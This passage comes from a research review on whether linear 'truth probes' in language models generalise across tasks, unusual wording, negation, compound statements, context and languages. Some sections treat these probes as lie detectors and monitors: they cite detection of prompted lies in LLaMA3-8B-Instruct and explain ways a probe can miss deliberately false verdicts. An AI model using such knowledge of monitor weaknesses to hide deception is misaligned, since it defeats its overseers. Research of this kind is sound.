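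The lower rows of the table show that probes also learn details of a dataset that have nothing to do with truth. Adding the test dataset to the training data raised logistic regression's score by almost 8 points but the difference of means' score by only 2. Logistic regression fits its training data more closely, including these details. For example, in XSum, a news dataset, people wrote the true summaries and GPT-4 wrote the false ones. Logistic regression scored 65.6% on XSum without training on it and 90.2% after training on it. We would expect a similar gain if the probe had learned to recognise GPT-4's style.

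Authorship could also explain some of the transfer between tasks, since GPT models wrote false answers for several of the training datasets too. SciQ is a cleaner test because its science exam questions come with their own wrong options. The difference of means reached 82.6% accuracy on SciQ after training only on other tasks. This is good transfer, but asking the model directly was almost as accurate (81.7%).

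Liu and colleagues take their results as support for a universal "truthfulness hyperplane", the flat boundary that a linear probe draws between true and false. Their experiment shows that one boundary can work passably on many tasks, but not that the model itself relies on a single boundary. Signals specific to each task could account for much of the gap between 70% and perfect accuracy.

Two papers on probes that predict whether a model's own answers are correct found that they transfer less well between tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the probe directions for different tasks are at right angles, so knowing the direction for one task is little help in finding the direction for another. According to a summary in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), Hadas Orgad and colleagues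 also found that such probes often fail on new datasets, although they may transfer between tasks that need similar skills.

Neither result directly contradicts Marks and Tegmark's, because their probes classified statements that someone else had written, not the model's own answers. A probe for the model's own answers has to detect signs that the model has made a mistake, and those signs may be quite different for mistakes in arithmetic than for mistakes in recalling a name.

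### Facts to recall and answers to work out

Moving from cities to arithmetic changes both the topic and what the model has to do. Poulis and colleagues separated the two by writing nine tasks that need different numbers of steps. Six use only the locations of cities, so the model needs the same kind of knowledge for each of them. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a separate probe for each task and layer.

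| What the model must do | Example | Where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact | "The city of Paris is in France." | Early to middle layers |
| Recall one fact and apply "not" | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | Early to middle layers |
| Recall two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle layers |
| Count among two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | Early to middle layers |
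| Count among five cities | Exactly 2 of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany | Late layers |
| Make two counts among six cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 is in Greece | Late layers |
| Do one, two or three arithmetic operations | "(37 + 15) - 4 = 48." | Late layers |

To judge the statement about five cities, the model has to look up five countries, count the German cities and compare the total with 2. A probe can't detect whether the model judges the statement true until the model has done this. The model can judge the statement about two cities without counting, by checking whether both are in France. The probe could read truth at about the same depth as for two facts joined by "and", which suggests that the model takes this shortcut. Arithmetic resembles the longer counting tasks because it also requires intermediate steps. To check (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13,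 the model needs two intermediate results before the final comparison.

A probe may fail to transfer because of the layer it was tested on. Researchers often choose one layer and run every test there. Bao and colleagues used the thirteenth of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, where true and false simple statements separate most clearly. The model may not have finished a calculation by that layer, so a probe could fail on arithmetic there even if its direction is right. Poulis and colleagues found that the best layer differed from task to task, so they recommend probing many layers.

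Using a later layer solves only part of the problem. For simple facts, the probes' directions changed sharply in the middle layers and then stayed similar from one late layer to the next, but they stabilized much less for long counts and arithmetic. Poulis and colleagues also found that transfer gets considerably worse when a task requires only a few extra steps. They conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts and fail when the model has to compute and store intermediate results.

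The conclusion may depend partly on the size of the models, which had between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Poulis and colleagues labelled each statement by its actual truth, but a small model that reads a three-step sum without writing out any working may not reach the right result. A probe would then fail because the model had not worked out whether the statement was true. To distinguish this from a failure of the probe itself, one would need to know which sums each model can do in a single pass.

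Most earlier studies gave the model a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues also compared this with prompts that explicitly told the model to judge whether the statement was correct. The instruction changed the probes' directions significantly and could improve transfer to tasks that depend on recalled facts.

A plausible reason is that a model reading "37 + 15 = 52" can predict the text that follows without checking the sum, whereas a model that must give a verdict has to check it. But the instruction also prepares the model to write a particular word, such as "correct". A probe trained under the instruction could be detecting that upcoming word rather than whether the statement is true, which would make it less useful for catching deliberately false verdicts. The instruction's effect on the model also means that a probe trained on bare statements may lose accuracy when a user asks for a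 judgement, even if the statements stay the same.

### Statements in unfamiliar wording

Haller and colleagues kept the facts and changed the presentation. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, put clauses in the inverted order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, translated statements into French and Spanish, and negated them. To measure how unusual the results were, they used *perplexity*:

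perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave token i after reading the ones before it. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. Perplexity is higher when the model gives the tokens lower probabilities. For OLMo, a family of models with public training data, Haller and colleagues confirmed that a statement's perplexity closely tracks how often its phrases occur in that data.

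They trained new probes on each altered dataset, over 2,000 probes in all, using ten models and four datasets, so they did not test transfer. A transferred probe may fail because the signal has moved to another direction. Retraining can find the new direction, so if the retrained probe also does badly, the signal itself has become weaker or harder to extract.

Three methods were tested with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements: a linear probe, a small neural network, and asking the model directly. All three had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original wording. Their AUROC fell as perplexity rose, and it fell fastest for asking the model directly. The pattern was similar on the other datasets. On MMLU, it also held for questions that the model had answered correctly in an ordinary test, so the signal can weaken when the wording changes even if the model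 can answer the question correctly.

Some of the decline is probably unavoidable. A careful human reader can still understand the altered statements, but a typo in a city's name can prevent a model from identifying the city, leaving it no fact to compare the statement with. The decline is more troubling when the words remain intact, as with inverted word order, where accuracy also fell roughly in line with perplexity.

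The effect also depended on the subject. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, true and false answers to MMLU's sociology and marketing questions were easy to separate and remained so after the changes. Answers to high-school world history questions were also easy to separate at first but became much harder to separate after the changes. Topics with more familiar wording were not more robust, contrary to what Haller and colleagues expected. For example, electrical engineering was more robust than US history, even though its wording was less familiar. Sentence length may partly explain this, since the history questions tend to be long and topics with longer sentences were sometimes less robust.

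Larger models were not reliably better either. The probes declined fastest on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the largest model tested, and slowest on the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3. This contrasts with the trend that both Marks and Tegmark and Bao and colleagues found for clean statements. A larger model may have a truth signal that covers more topics but still depends heavily on familiar phrasing. The exact rates may be unreliable, because Haller and colleagues give two very different slopes (−1.76 and −0.53) for the same model and type of probe on MMLU.

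### Which change makes a probe fail?

Changing only the topic lowers probe accuracy only a little in capable models. Probes trained on statements about numbers still scored 97% on statements about Spanish words, even though the sentence pattern changed too. The clear failures between similar subjects come from weak models, such as LLaMA-2-7B, or from training data with a confounder, such as "larger" statements without "smaller" ones. More balanced data can fix the confounding. Haller and colleagues' results for history and sociology fit this pattern less well, but they concern how robust each topic is to rewording, not whether a probe can move between topics.

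Results conflict when the task changes. Probes trained on simple statements transferred to exam questions, but probes trained on TruthfulQA failed on almost all other datasets. The training data probably explains much of this difference. For example, a probe trained on TruthfulQA could learn to recognise popular myths, which would not help it on other datasets. The model matters too. Liu and colleagues ran their TruthfulQA experiment on LLaMA-2-7B-chat, one of the two models in which Bao and colleagues found no consistent direction on any topic. Nobody has shown that TruthfulQA probes would fail as badly on a stronger model.

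The tasks also use a broad definition of truth. The better ending to a story is not a fact about the world, so a probe that doesn't distinguish it from a worse ending might track truth more accurately than one that does.

As problems get harder, the truth signal appears in later layers or not at all. Testing at a single layer can't distinguish a signal that appears later from one that is absent or lies in a different direction. Testing every layer and separately checking whether the model can solve the problem would narrow down the explanation. Letting the model write out its working might also help, because the intermediate results would then be in the text.

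Unfamiliar wording is harder to deal with, since even new probes trained on the altered text did worse. More varied training data may keep a probe from relying on a misleading cue, but it cannot supply information that the model failed to extract.

Most tests change several of these at once. An MMLU question on law differs from "The salmon is a fish" in topic, uses a question-and-answer format, requires more reasoning and has much longer sentences. Any of these differences could cause a low score, and a monitor for real conversations would have to handle all of them together.

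## What does the word "not" do to the truth direction?

Adding "not" to a simple statement reverses its truth value and changes little else. "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" share a topic and depend on the same fact, so a probe that tracks truth should classify both equally well. But probes trained only on affirmative statements often label true negated statements false and false ones true.

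### The first negation test

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA-30B, an early Meta model with 60 layers. They used the six original topics plus a large set of statements about capital cities, and wrote negated versions of some statements about scientific facts and companies. In the basic test, they trained on affirmative statements about every topic except the one they were testing, and kept the best of ten classifiers each time.

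| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, affirmative | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Scientific facts, negated | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| The same, with extra training | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies, affirmative | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Companies, negated | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| The same, with extra training | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. The classifier's score of 37% is informative because reversing every verdict would raise it to 63%. The classifier had found something related to truth, but it had the wrong sign for statements containing "not".

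Accuracy was at most 63% even though the extra training included the affirmative version of every test statement and negated statements about the other subject. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original classifiers had probably found some other feature that correlates with truth only in affirmative sentences.

They also tried CCS, a method from Burns and colleagues that uses pairs of opposite statements instead of labels. Here, each pair was a statement and its negation. The probes satisfied the CCS formula almost perfectly, but their accuracy was only 50–57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. At the last layer, their average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones.

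The formula permits this because a probe that outputs 1 for every affirmative sentence and 0 for every negated one has zero loss. Its probabilities for each pair add up to one and show no uncertainty. Burns and colleagues subtract each group's average activation to prevent this solution. Levinstein and Herrmann did the same, but it didn't work. The correction may have failed because the probe behind their reported figures was a small neural network, which could still distinguish the groups by how their activations scatter around the average.

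### Does the failure mean that models have no beliefs?

Some critics argue that a system trained only to predict the next token cannot have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that tracking what is true may be a good way to predict text, so whether such a system has beliefs is an empirical question, but they doubt that existing probes can answer it.

Researchers can label only statements whose truth is uncontroversial. For such statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by the scientific community". Adding negated sentences to the training data rules out the first property. Ruling out common belief is harder because it requires statements that most people get wrong but researchers can still label with confidence.

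Logical consistency doesn't single out truth either. For any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore be as consistent as a probe for truth.

Even an accurate probe might not reveal a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor makes excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or trade on them. Similarly, a probe can turn information in the activations into correct verdicts that don't affect what the model does.

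### Two truth directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the reversal with two directions. They model an activation h as

h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is an average activation, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, separates true statements from false ones, whether they are affirmative or negated. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, separates them one way in affirmative statements and the opposite way in negated ones.

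Despite its name, t_P does not record whether a sentence contains "not". Its sign depends on the product τ·p:

| Statement | τ | p | τ·p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Egypt | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Egypt | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The product is +1 whenever "Paris" appears with "France". In effect, t_P gives the truth value the sentence would have without "not". Marks and Tegmark had already suspected that such a feature existed, and called it "close association".

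Such a feature might reflect a match with a stored fact, or just how predictable the words are. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for statements about cities but −0.63 for their negations. For statements about Spanish translations, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country.

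The formula shows what goes wrong when the training data is all affirmative. With p = +1, the average true activation is μ + t_G + t_P and the average false one is μ − t_G − t_P. The difference of means therefore points along

w = t_G + t_P

A negated statement, with p = −1, sits at τ(t_G − t_P) from its average, so its score is

w·τ(t_G − t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The cross terms cancel, so this holds for any angle between the two directions. The μ term shifts all negated statements equally, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

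The result depends only on which direction is longer. In these examples, t_G lies along the first axis and t_P along the second:

| t_G | t_P | True affirmative | True negated | False negated | Verdicts on negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 5 | −3 | 3 | Reversed |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | Chance |
| (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 5 | 3 | −3 | Correct |

False affirmative statements score −5, −2 and −5, so the probe classifies affirmative statements perfectly in all three cases. Testing it on more affirmative statements would not reveal the problem.

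When the training data contains equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, and half of each are true, the t_P terms cancel in both averages and the difference of means points along t_G alone. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, every true statement then scores |t_G|² and every false one scores −|t_G|², whether it is affirmative or negated.

Adding a few negated statements to the training data is not enough to isolate the general truth direction t_G, at least for this kind of probe. In general, the difference of means points along t_G + p̄·t_P, where p̄ is the average polarity of the training statements. When Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements about companies to roughly 16,000 affirmative ones, p̄ fell only from 1 to about 0.93. They used a neural network, which can learn more from rare examples, so the formula applies only loosely. Still, the small improvement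 they found does not show that the model lacked a general truth direction.

Bürger and colleagues trained their own classifier, TTPD, on simple affirmative and negated statements. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, TTPD classified simple statements with 94% accuracy. They also tested it on 52 realistic scenarios in which the prompt led LLaMA3-8B-Instruct to say something false. In the first version of the paper, TTPD detected these lies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. Their conference slides give 93.8% for the final version.

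The two-direction pattern appeared in models from the LLaMA and Gemma families, with and without instruction training, but t_G may not be a basic feature of these models. A reader discussing the summary suggested that t_G could be a mixture of several narrower features, in which case the probe might fail on, say, French text. Bürger agreed that the experiments could not rule this out, but said t_G worked reasonably well on new topics, new types of statement and sentences ending in "!" instead of a full stop.

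### How the balance changes between layers

Bürger and colleagues analysed one layer of each model. Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the balance between the two directions shifts as the model processes a sentence.

Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. But at layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. In the middle layers this reversal disappeared, and the same kind of probe classified negated statements well.

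Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variance in the activations each direction explained:

| Layer | t_P | t_G |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | declining | larger than t_P |

In the formula, each term adds variance in proportion to its squared length, so at layer 7 |t_P|² is roughly four times |t_G|², as in the reversed example above. Layer 12, which matches the layer Bürger and colleagues analysed, corresponds to the example at chance. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a permanent property of how it represents truth.

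Marks and Tegmark had seen signs of the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. Statements about cities and their negations separated into true and false along opposite directions in early layers, perpendicular directions around layer 12, and aligned directions in later layers. The formula predicts all three stages. The truth direction is t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and t_G − t_P for negated ones, so the dot product of the two directions is |t_G|² − |t_P|². This is negative when t_P is longer, zero when the lengths are equal, and positive when t_G is longer. The same quantity determines whether a probe transfers.

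The early probes capture more than sentence polarity, the surface feature Poulis and colleagues say they capture. None of the affirmative test statements contains "not", so a probe that detected only polarity would have an AUROC of 0.5 on them, and these probes were nearly perfect. By layer 4 the model must already have linked Paris to France. It seems to compute first whether the two belong together and to account for "not" several layers later. This interpretation fits the numbers but rests on decoding alone, and nobody has yet shown that the later layers compute t_G from t_P.

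If the two directions don't overlap, they account for only about half of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and two-thirds at layer 12. Some of the rest could come from directions specific to particular topics.

The shift between layers bears on a disagreement about what causes the failures. Bao and colleagues argue that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probing method, because simple probes transfer to negated statements when the model is capable enough. Bao and colleagues expected the affirmative and general truth directions to become more alike in stronger models, so they saw little need for TTPD. When they tried TTPD on yes/no questions about a passage, its outputs resembled those of an ordinary difference-of-means probe.

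But Bao and colleagues tested each model at a single layer, between a third and two-fifths of the way through. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong at about that depth, which would explain why transfer beat chance on some topics but not others. A weaker model might make the same shift later. Consistent with this, Poulis and colleagues found strong transfer between affirmative and negated statements about cities in all four of their models, including one with only 2 billion parameters.

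Late layers don't always solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann tested only layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, and most of the classifiers they trained on affirmative statements alone were worse than chance on negated ones. Their model was older, their classifier was not linear, and their statements covered a much wider range of facts than the locations of cities. Any of these could explain the difference, and no experiment has tested them separately. A probe that will be used on negated text therefore needs to be tested on it, whichever layer the probe uses.

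### Statements joined by "and" or "or"

"Not" reverses the truth value of the statement it modifies. In a compound statement joined by "and" or "or", changing one half from false to true never changes the whole from true to false. A probe that adds up the truth signals from the two halves should therefore do quite well on these statements, even if the model does not represent what the joining word means.

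Bao and colleagues trained probes in Llama-3.1-8B on simple affirmative and negated statements, then tested them on pairs of affirmative statements joined by "and" or "or". Every probe beat chance on every topic. The probes were clearly more accurate on statements with "and" than on those with "or" for three topics: animals, chemical symbols and Spanish translations. Bao and colleagues suggest that "or" is harder for the model to interpret. Another possibility is that the model's training data contained few sentences like "Paris is in France or Lyon is in Spain", since a writer who knew the facts would have no reason to write one.

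*Truth is Universal* also reports that t_G transfers to types of statement absent from its training data. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on single affirmative statements about cities worked well at layer 25 on pairs of statements joined by "and". Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements containing "and" separate later in the model than simple ones do.

Beating chance on these tests requires little logic. Suppose each true half adds 1 to a probe's score and each false half subtracts 1:

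| First half | Second half | Score | With "and" | With "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 2 | True | True |
| True | False | 0 | False | True |
| False | True | 0 | False | True |
| False | False | −2 | False | False |

Among the "and" statements, the true ones score 2 and the false ones score 0 or −2. Among the "or" statements, the true ones score 0 or 2 and the false ones score −2. Every true statement in each set scores higher than every false one, so the probe gets an AUROC of 1 on both sets without distinguishing "and" from "or". Even a probe that used only the second half of each statement would reach 0.83 on the "and" statements if the three kinds of false statement were equally common.

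Bao and colleagues tested the two sets separately, so their results can't show whether the probes respond to the joining word. A test that mixed the two sets could show this. "Paris is in France and Lyon is in Spain" is false, and the same sentence with "or" is true, but a probe that only adds the scores of the two halves gives both sentences a 0.

### When another sentence changes the verdict

Logical relations also hold between sentences. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tests whether probes are sensitive to these relations by placing a premise, either affirmed or negated, before the statement that the probe classifies. For example, "The lamp is not plugged in" should make "The lamp is on" less likely to be true. The premises changed the probes' outputs. Some sensitivity is desirable, because what follows from a text depends on what the text has already stated. But irrelevant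 information also changed the outputs, and it should not affect a probe for truth.

The same paper tests whether a premise's position along the truth direction causally affects where a later statement falls along it. The results suggest that it does, so the model appears to use the direction to draw inferences, and not only to record their outcomes.

Context seems to affect the truth direction in much the same pattern across layers as negation does. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared the truth directions for statements with and without context in four models. The two directions were roughly at right angles in early layers and converged in the middle layers. A probe trained at an early layer on statements without context may therefore fail on the same statements inside a longer text, even if the text contains no "not". Context also generally moved the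 representations of true and false statements further apart.

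## Does the same truth direction work in other languages?

Translating a statement changes its words but not whether it is true, so translation is a good test of whether a truth signal depends on wording. There are three distinct claims to consider: a model may answer questions about as truthfully in Arabic as in English, its activations may distinguish true Arabic statements from false ones, and the direction that does this for English may also work for Arabic. A model could satisfy the first two claims with a separate truth direction for each language. The second claim has good support in widely used languages, but the evidence for the third is mostly indirect.

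### Truthful answers in five languages

Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, had professionals translate the 817 questions in TruthfulQA into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. They put the questions to 12 models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families, and trained another model to judge the answers. The table shows the percentage judged truthful for the instruction-tuned models:

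| Model | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 76.5 | 72.2 | 69.1 | 67.1 | 55.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B (best) | 84.0 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 77.8 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (worst) | 71.0 | 66.2 | 61.2 | 55.6 | 40.6 |

Calvo Figueras and colleagues describe the differences as smaller than expected. That is fair for Spanish, but the gap between English and Basque averages 21 points.

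Models without instruction tuning often seemed more truthful in other languages than in English. Human raters judged 36% of Llama 3 70B's English answers and 58% of its Spanish ones truthful. But TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, and only 67% of the Spanish answers were informative, compared with 98% of the English ones.

The gaps between languages were smaller when the instruction-tuned models only had to assign probabilities to ready-made answers. The models then averaged 57.7% in English, 58.2% in Galician and 51.7% in Basque. They may therefore be able to identify some true answers that they fail to write, although this measure agreed less well with human raters. The study measured only outputs, so it can't show what the activations contain.

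### When the activations know more than the answer shows

Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, compared the two directly. They gave eight instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. Each prompt asked for the word TRUE or FALSE, and a claim's score was how strongly the model favoured TRUE. They also trained linear probes on half the claims in each language and tested them on the other half. These are the average AUROCs:

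| Method | English | Seven other languages |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own verdict | 0.870 | 0.823 |
| Linear probe | 0.935 | 0.910 |

The clearest case was Llama-3B in Arabic, where the model's verdicts had an AUROC of 0.523, barely better than guessing, but a probe reached 0.871. The probe can't simply have been detecting which word the model was about to write, because that word carried almost no information about truth.

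Ahmad and colleagues divide the language gap in the models' verdicts into two roughly equal parts. Probes do 0.026 worse outside English, so the activations contain a weaker signal in other languages. The other 0.021 arises because the models make less use of the signal they have. Some of this second part may come from the prompt, which asked for the English words TRUE and FALSE in every language, so a model judging an Arabic claim had to switch languages to answer.

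The claims are also less varied than their description as a mixture of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts suggests. All of them fill one of 18 templates, and nearly three-quarters concern twin cities, shared borders or official languages. The templates sometimes produce bad grammar. In Polish, for example, country names keep their dictionary form where the sentence needs a different ending. Odd wording weakens truth probes even within English, so bad grammar could account for part of the gap.

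### Rotating Arabic activations onto English ones

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that models encode truth in every language, but that the part of the activation carrying it is rotated relative to English. The later layers, which mostly learned from English, then look in the wrong place. Their method, RoSh (short for rotation–shift), tries to undo this. For Arabic, it replaces each activation h with

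(h − μ_Arabic)R + μ_English

Here μ_Arabic and μ_English are average activations over the same claims in the two languages. R is an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect the activations but doesn't change the distances or angles between them.

Their toy example shows how this works. Only two of its three coordinates matter, and the model reads its verdict from the first:

| Claim | English | Arabic | Arabic minus its mean, (5, 5) | After rotation |
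|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 1) | (4, 7) | (−1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| True | (2, −1) | (6, 7) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| False | (−2, 1) | (4, 3) | (−1, −2) | (−2, 1) |
| False | (−2, −1) | (6, 3) | (1, −2) | (−2, −1) |

In English, the first coordinate is 2 for true claims and −2 for false ones. In Arabic, it is 4 or 6 for both, so it can't distinguish true claims from false ones, although the second coordinate separates them perfectly. Subtracting the Arabic mean isn't enough, because it moves every claim by the same amount. Applying a quarter turn after the subtraction, so that (x, y) becomes (y, −x), puts each Arabic claim where its English counterpart lies. Adding the English mean then changes nothing, because it is (0, 0).

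Finding R requires translated pairs but no truth labels. If the rows of A and B hold the mean-subtracted Arabic and English activations for the same claims, R is the orthogonal matrix that makes AR as close as possible to B. The singular value decomposition AᵀB = UΣVᵀ gives R = UVᵀ. The claims must be paired correctly, because if someone matched every true Arabic claim in the example with a false English one, the fitted map would give true claims a score of −2 and false ones 2.

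In real models, RoSh corrects the activation at a single token position, just before the model answers, in up to three layers. Ahmad and colleagues used 750 claims to fit the corrections and the other 750 to test them. They did use truth labels to choose the layers.

| Model | English | Other languages, before | Other languages, after | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.857 | 0.740 | 0.829 | Arabic, 0.523 to 0.841 |
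| Mistral-7B | 0.834 | 0.704 | 0.809 | Portuguese, 0.646 to 0.896 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.865 | Chinese, 0.762 to 0.845 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.888 | 0.866 | 0.878 | Arabic, 0.859 to 0.892 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.860 | 0.833 | 0.844 | Russian, 0.830 to 0.863 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.885 | 0.879 | 0.889 | Arabic, 0.877 to 0.893 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.875 | 0.830 | 0.840 | German, 0.871 to 0.888 |
| Llama-70B | 0.879 | 0.865 | 0.883 | Chinese, 0.820 to 0.854 |

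The published averages for DeepSeek-67B (0.861 before and 0.872 after) are higher than those in the table, apparently because they leave out Arabic. Including Arabic lowers the average share of the language gap that RoSh closes from the published 75% to 68%, and means that the 0.823 average given earlier is slightly too high.

Scores rose in 51 of the 56 combinations of model and language and never fell by more than 0.005. Averaged over the models, Arabic gained most (0.75 to 0.81), though Llama-3B accounts for nearly two-thirds of that gain. Turkish and Portuguese each gained about 0.04, while German, which started closest to English, gained 0.01. Arabic scores remained poor in Mistral-7B (0.674) and DeepSeek-67B (0.658), so a rotation doesn't always separate true statements from false ones well.

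Control experiments show that the pairing and the restriction to rotations both matter. Across all models and languages, the average AUROC was 0.820 without correction and 0.853 with RoSh. It fell to 0.621 when Ahmad and colleagues paired each claim with a random English one, to 0.658 with a random rotation, and to 0.786 with an unrestricted linear map, which can also stretch activations or delete parts of them.

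### Does a rotation count against a shared representation?

If a probe trained in one language fails in another, that is evidence against a shared truth direction, but the two languages may still share a structure. In the toy example, the difference-of-means probe has the direction (4, 0) in English and (0, 4) in Arabic. These directions are at right angles, and the English probe has an AUROC of 0.5 on the Arabic claims. But a single rotation maps each of the four claims onto its translation, so the claims form the same pattern in both languages.

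Training a probe on both languages together would give the direction (2, 2), which ranks every true claim above every false one within each language. A multilingual probe can therefore succeed even if the model has a different truth direction for each language.

It is less certain that real truth directions are rotated this way. RoSh rotates the whole activation, including whatever else it encodes, so its success doesn't show that the truth direction itself was rotated. Shifting the mean without rotation gave 43% of the gain. A shift does nothing in the toy example, so the later layers of real models must respond to it in some other way, perhaps by processing the claim more like an English one.

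In an earlier version of their work, Ahmad and colleagues described the truth direction outside English as nearly at right angles to the direction that determines the model's answer. When they measured the angle, it was close to 90° in every language, including English. Two random directions in a space with so many dimensions would also be nearly at right angles, so we can't tell from this measurement whether the truth direction has rotated.

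The success of RoSh also doesn't show that a multilingual model has one truth representation for all its languages, because a rotation can align even separately trained models. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) studied models that shared no parameters and had each learned a single language from different text. One rotation, fitted to translated sentences, could align the activations of two such models. When the researchers rotated an activation from the English model and inserted it into the German one, the German model usually switched to the English model's answer to a question about a capital city. Similar languages describing the same world can apparently produce similar structures in separate models.

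The models that hardly needed correcting provide better evidence that languages share a truth direction. A model's preference for TRUE over FALSE is a score along a direction in the last layer, and that direction is the same for every language. In Qwen-32B, this score had an AUROC of 0.885 in English and averaged 0.879 in the other seven languages before any correction. This suggests that a capable model can represent verdicts from many languages along one direction by the last layer. But the model was about to output the same English words, TRUE or FALSE, in every language, so this is weak evidence about the middle layers, where researchers usually place truth probes.

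A direct test would be to train a probe on English statements and apply it unchanged to their translations. This could also be used to check whether the general truth direction in *Truth is Universal* fails on French text. Ahmad and colleagues instead fitted each probe in the language they tested it on, as Haller and colleagues did with their French and Spanish translations.

*The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) offers a model for such a test. It took a probe for grammatical agreement from each of 17 languages and tested it on the other 16, making 272 ordered pairs. Accuracy fell as the languages became less similar, with a correlation of −0.66 between accuracy and distance. In four languages the probe did no better than chance even on its own language, so its failure on other languages doesn't show whether agreement transfers. If truth follows the same pattern, an English truth probe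 should work better on German than on Turkish. But truth might transfer better, because grammatical agreement depends on each language's rules, while a fact such as the location of Paris is the same in every language.

### Carrying English evidence into Hindi

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, transferred information about truth between languages without using activations. They measured how probable a model finds a claim after a prefix such as "The following statement is factually true:" and again after one that calls it false. The evidence for the claim is

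E = log q_true − log q_false

where q_true and q_false are the two probabilities. They divided this by the claim's length in tokens and averaged it over five pairs of prefixes.

Across 24 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the score had an average AUROC of 0.78 in English, 0.70 to 0.73 in five other European languages, 0.60 in Thai and 0.58 in Hindi. None of the nine other methods Srey and colleagues tried exceeded 0.65 in Thai or Hindi. They suspect that the models have a weak signal in these languages. However, all ten methods rely on the models' output probabilities, and Llama-3B's results in Arabic show that activations can contain a strong signal when the output doesn't. Probes in Hindi and Thai could help settle whether the signal is also weak in the activations.

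They then fine-tuned small add-on sets of weights, without using Hindi truth labels, so that each Hindi claim would have the same evidence score as its English translation. For example, suppose the log probabilities per token are −2.0 (true) and −2.3 (false) in English, but −3.5 and −3.5 in Hindi. The training pushes the difference in Hindi from 0 towards 0.3, but doesn't require Hindi text to become as probable as English text. For comparison, they also trained versions to match both log probabilities.

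| Qwen-3.5-4B | German AUROC | Hindi AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.850 | 0.570 |
| Matching both log probabilities | 0.759 | 0.571 |
| Matching only their difference | 0.874 | 0.705 |

The model's AUROC in English was 0.879, so matching the difference closed 44% of the gap between Hindi and English. In the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B, the AUROC for Hindi rose only from 0.514 to 0.571. These results suggest that fine-tuning can transfer information about truth without changing other differences between languages. But fine-tuning, unlike a probe, changes the model, so the gain doesn't show that Hindi and English already shared a truth signal. Srey and colleagues also trained and tested on the same topics, so the model may have learned some facts about those topics in Hindi.

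### Languages with little training text

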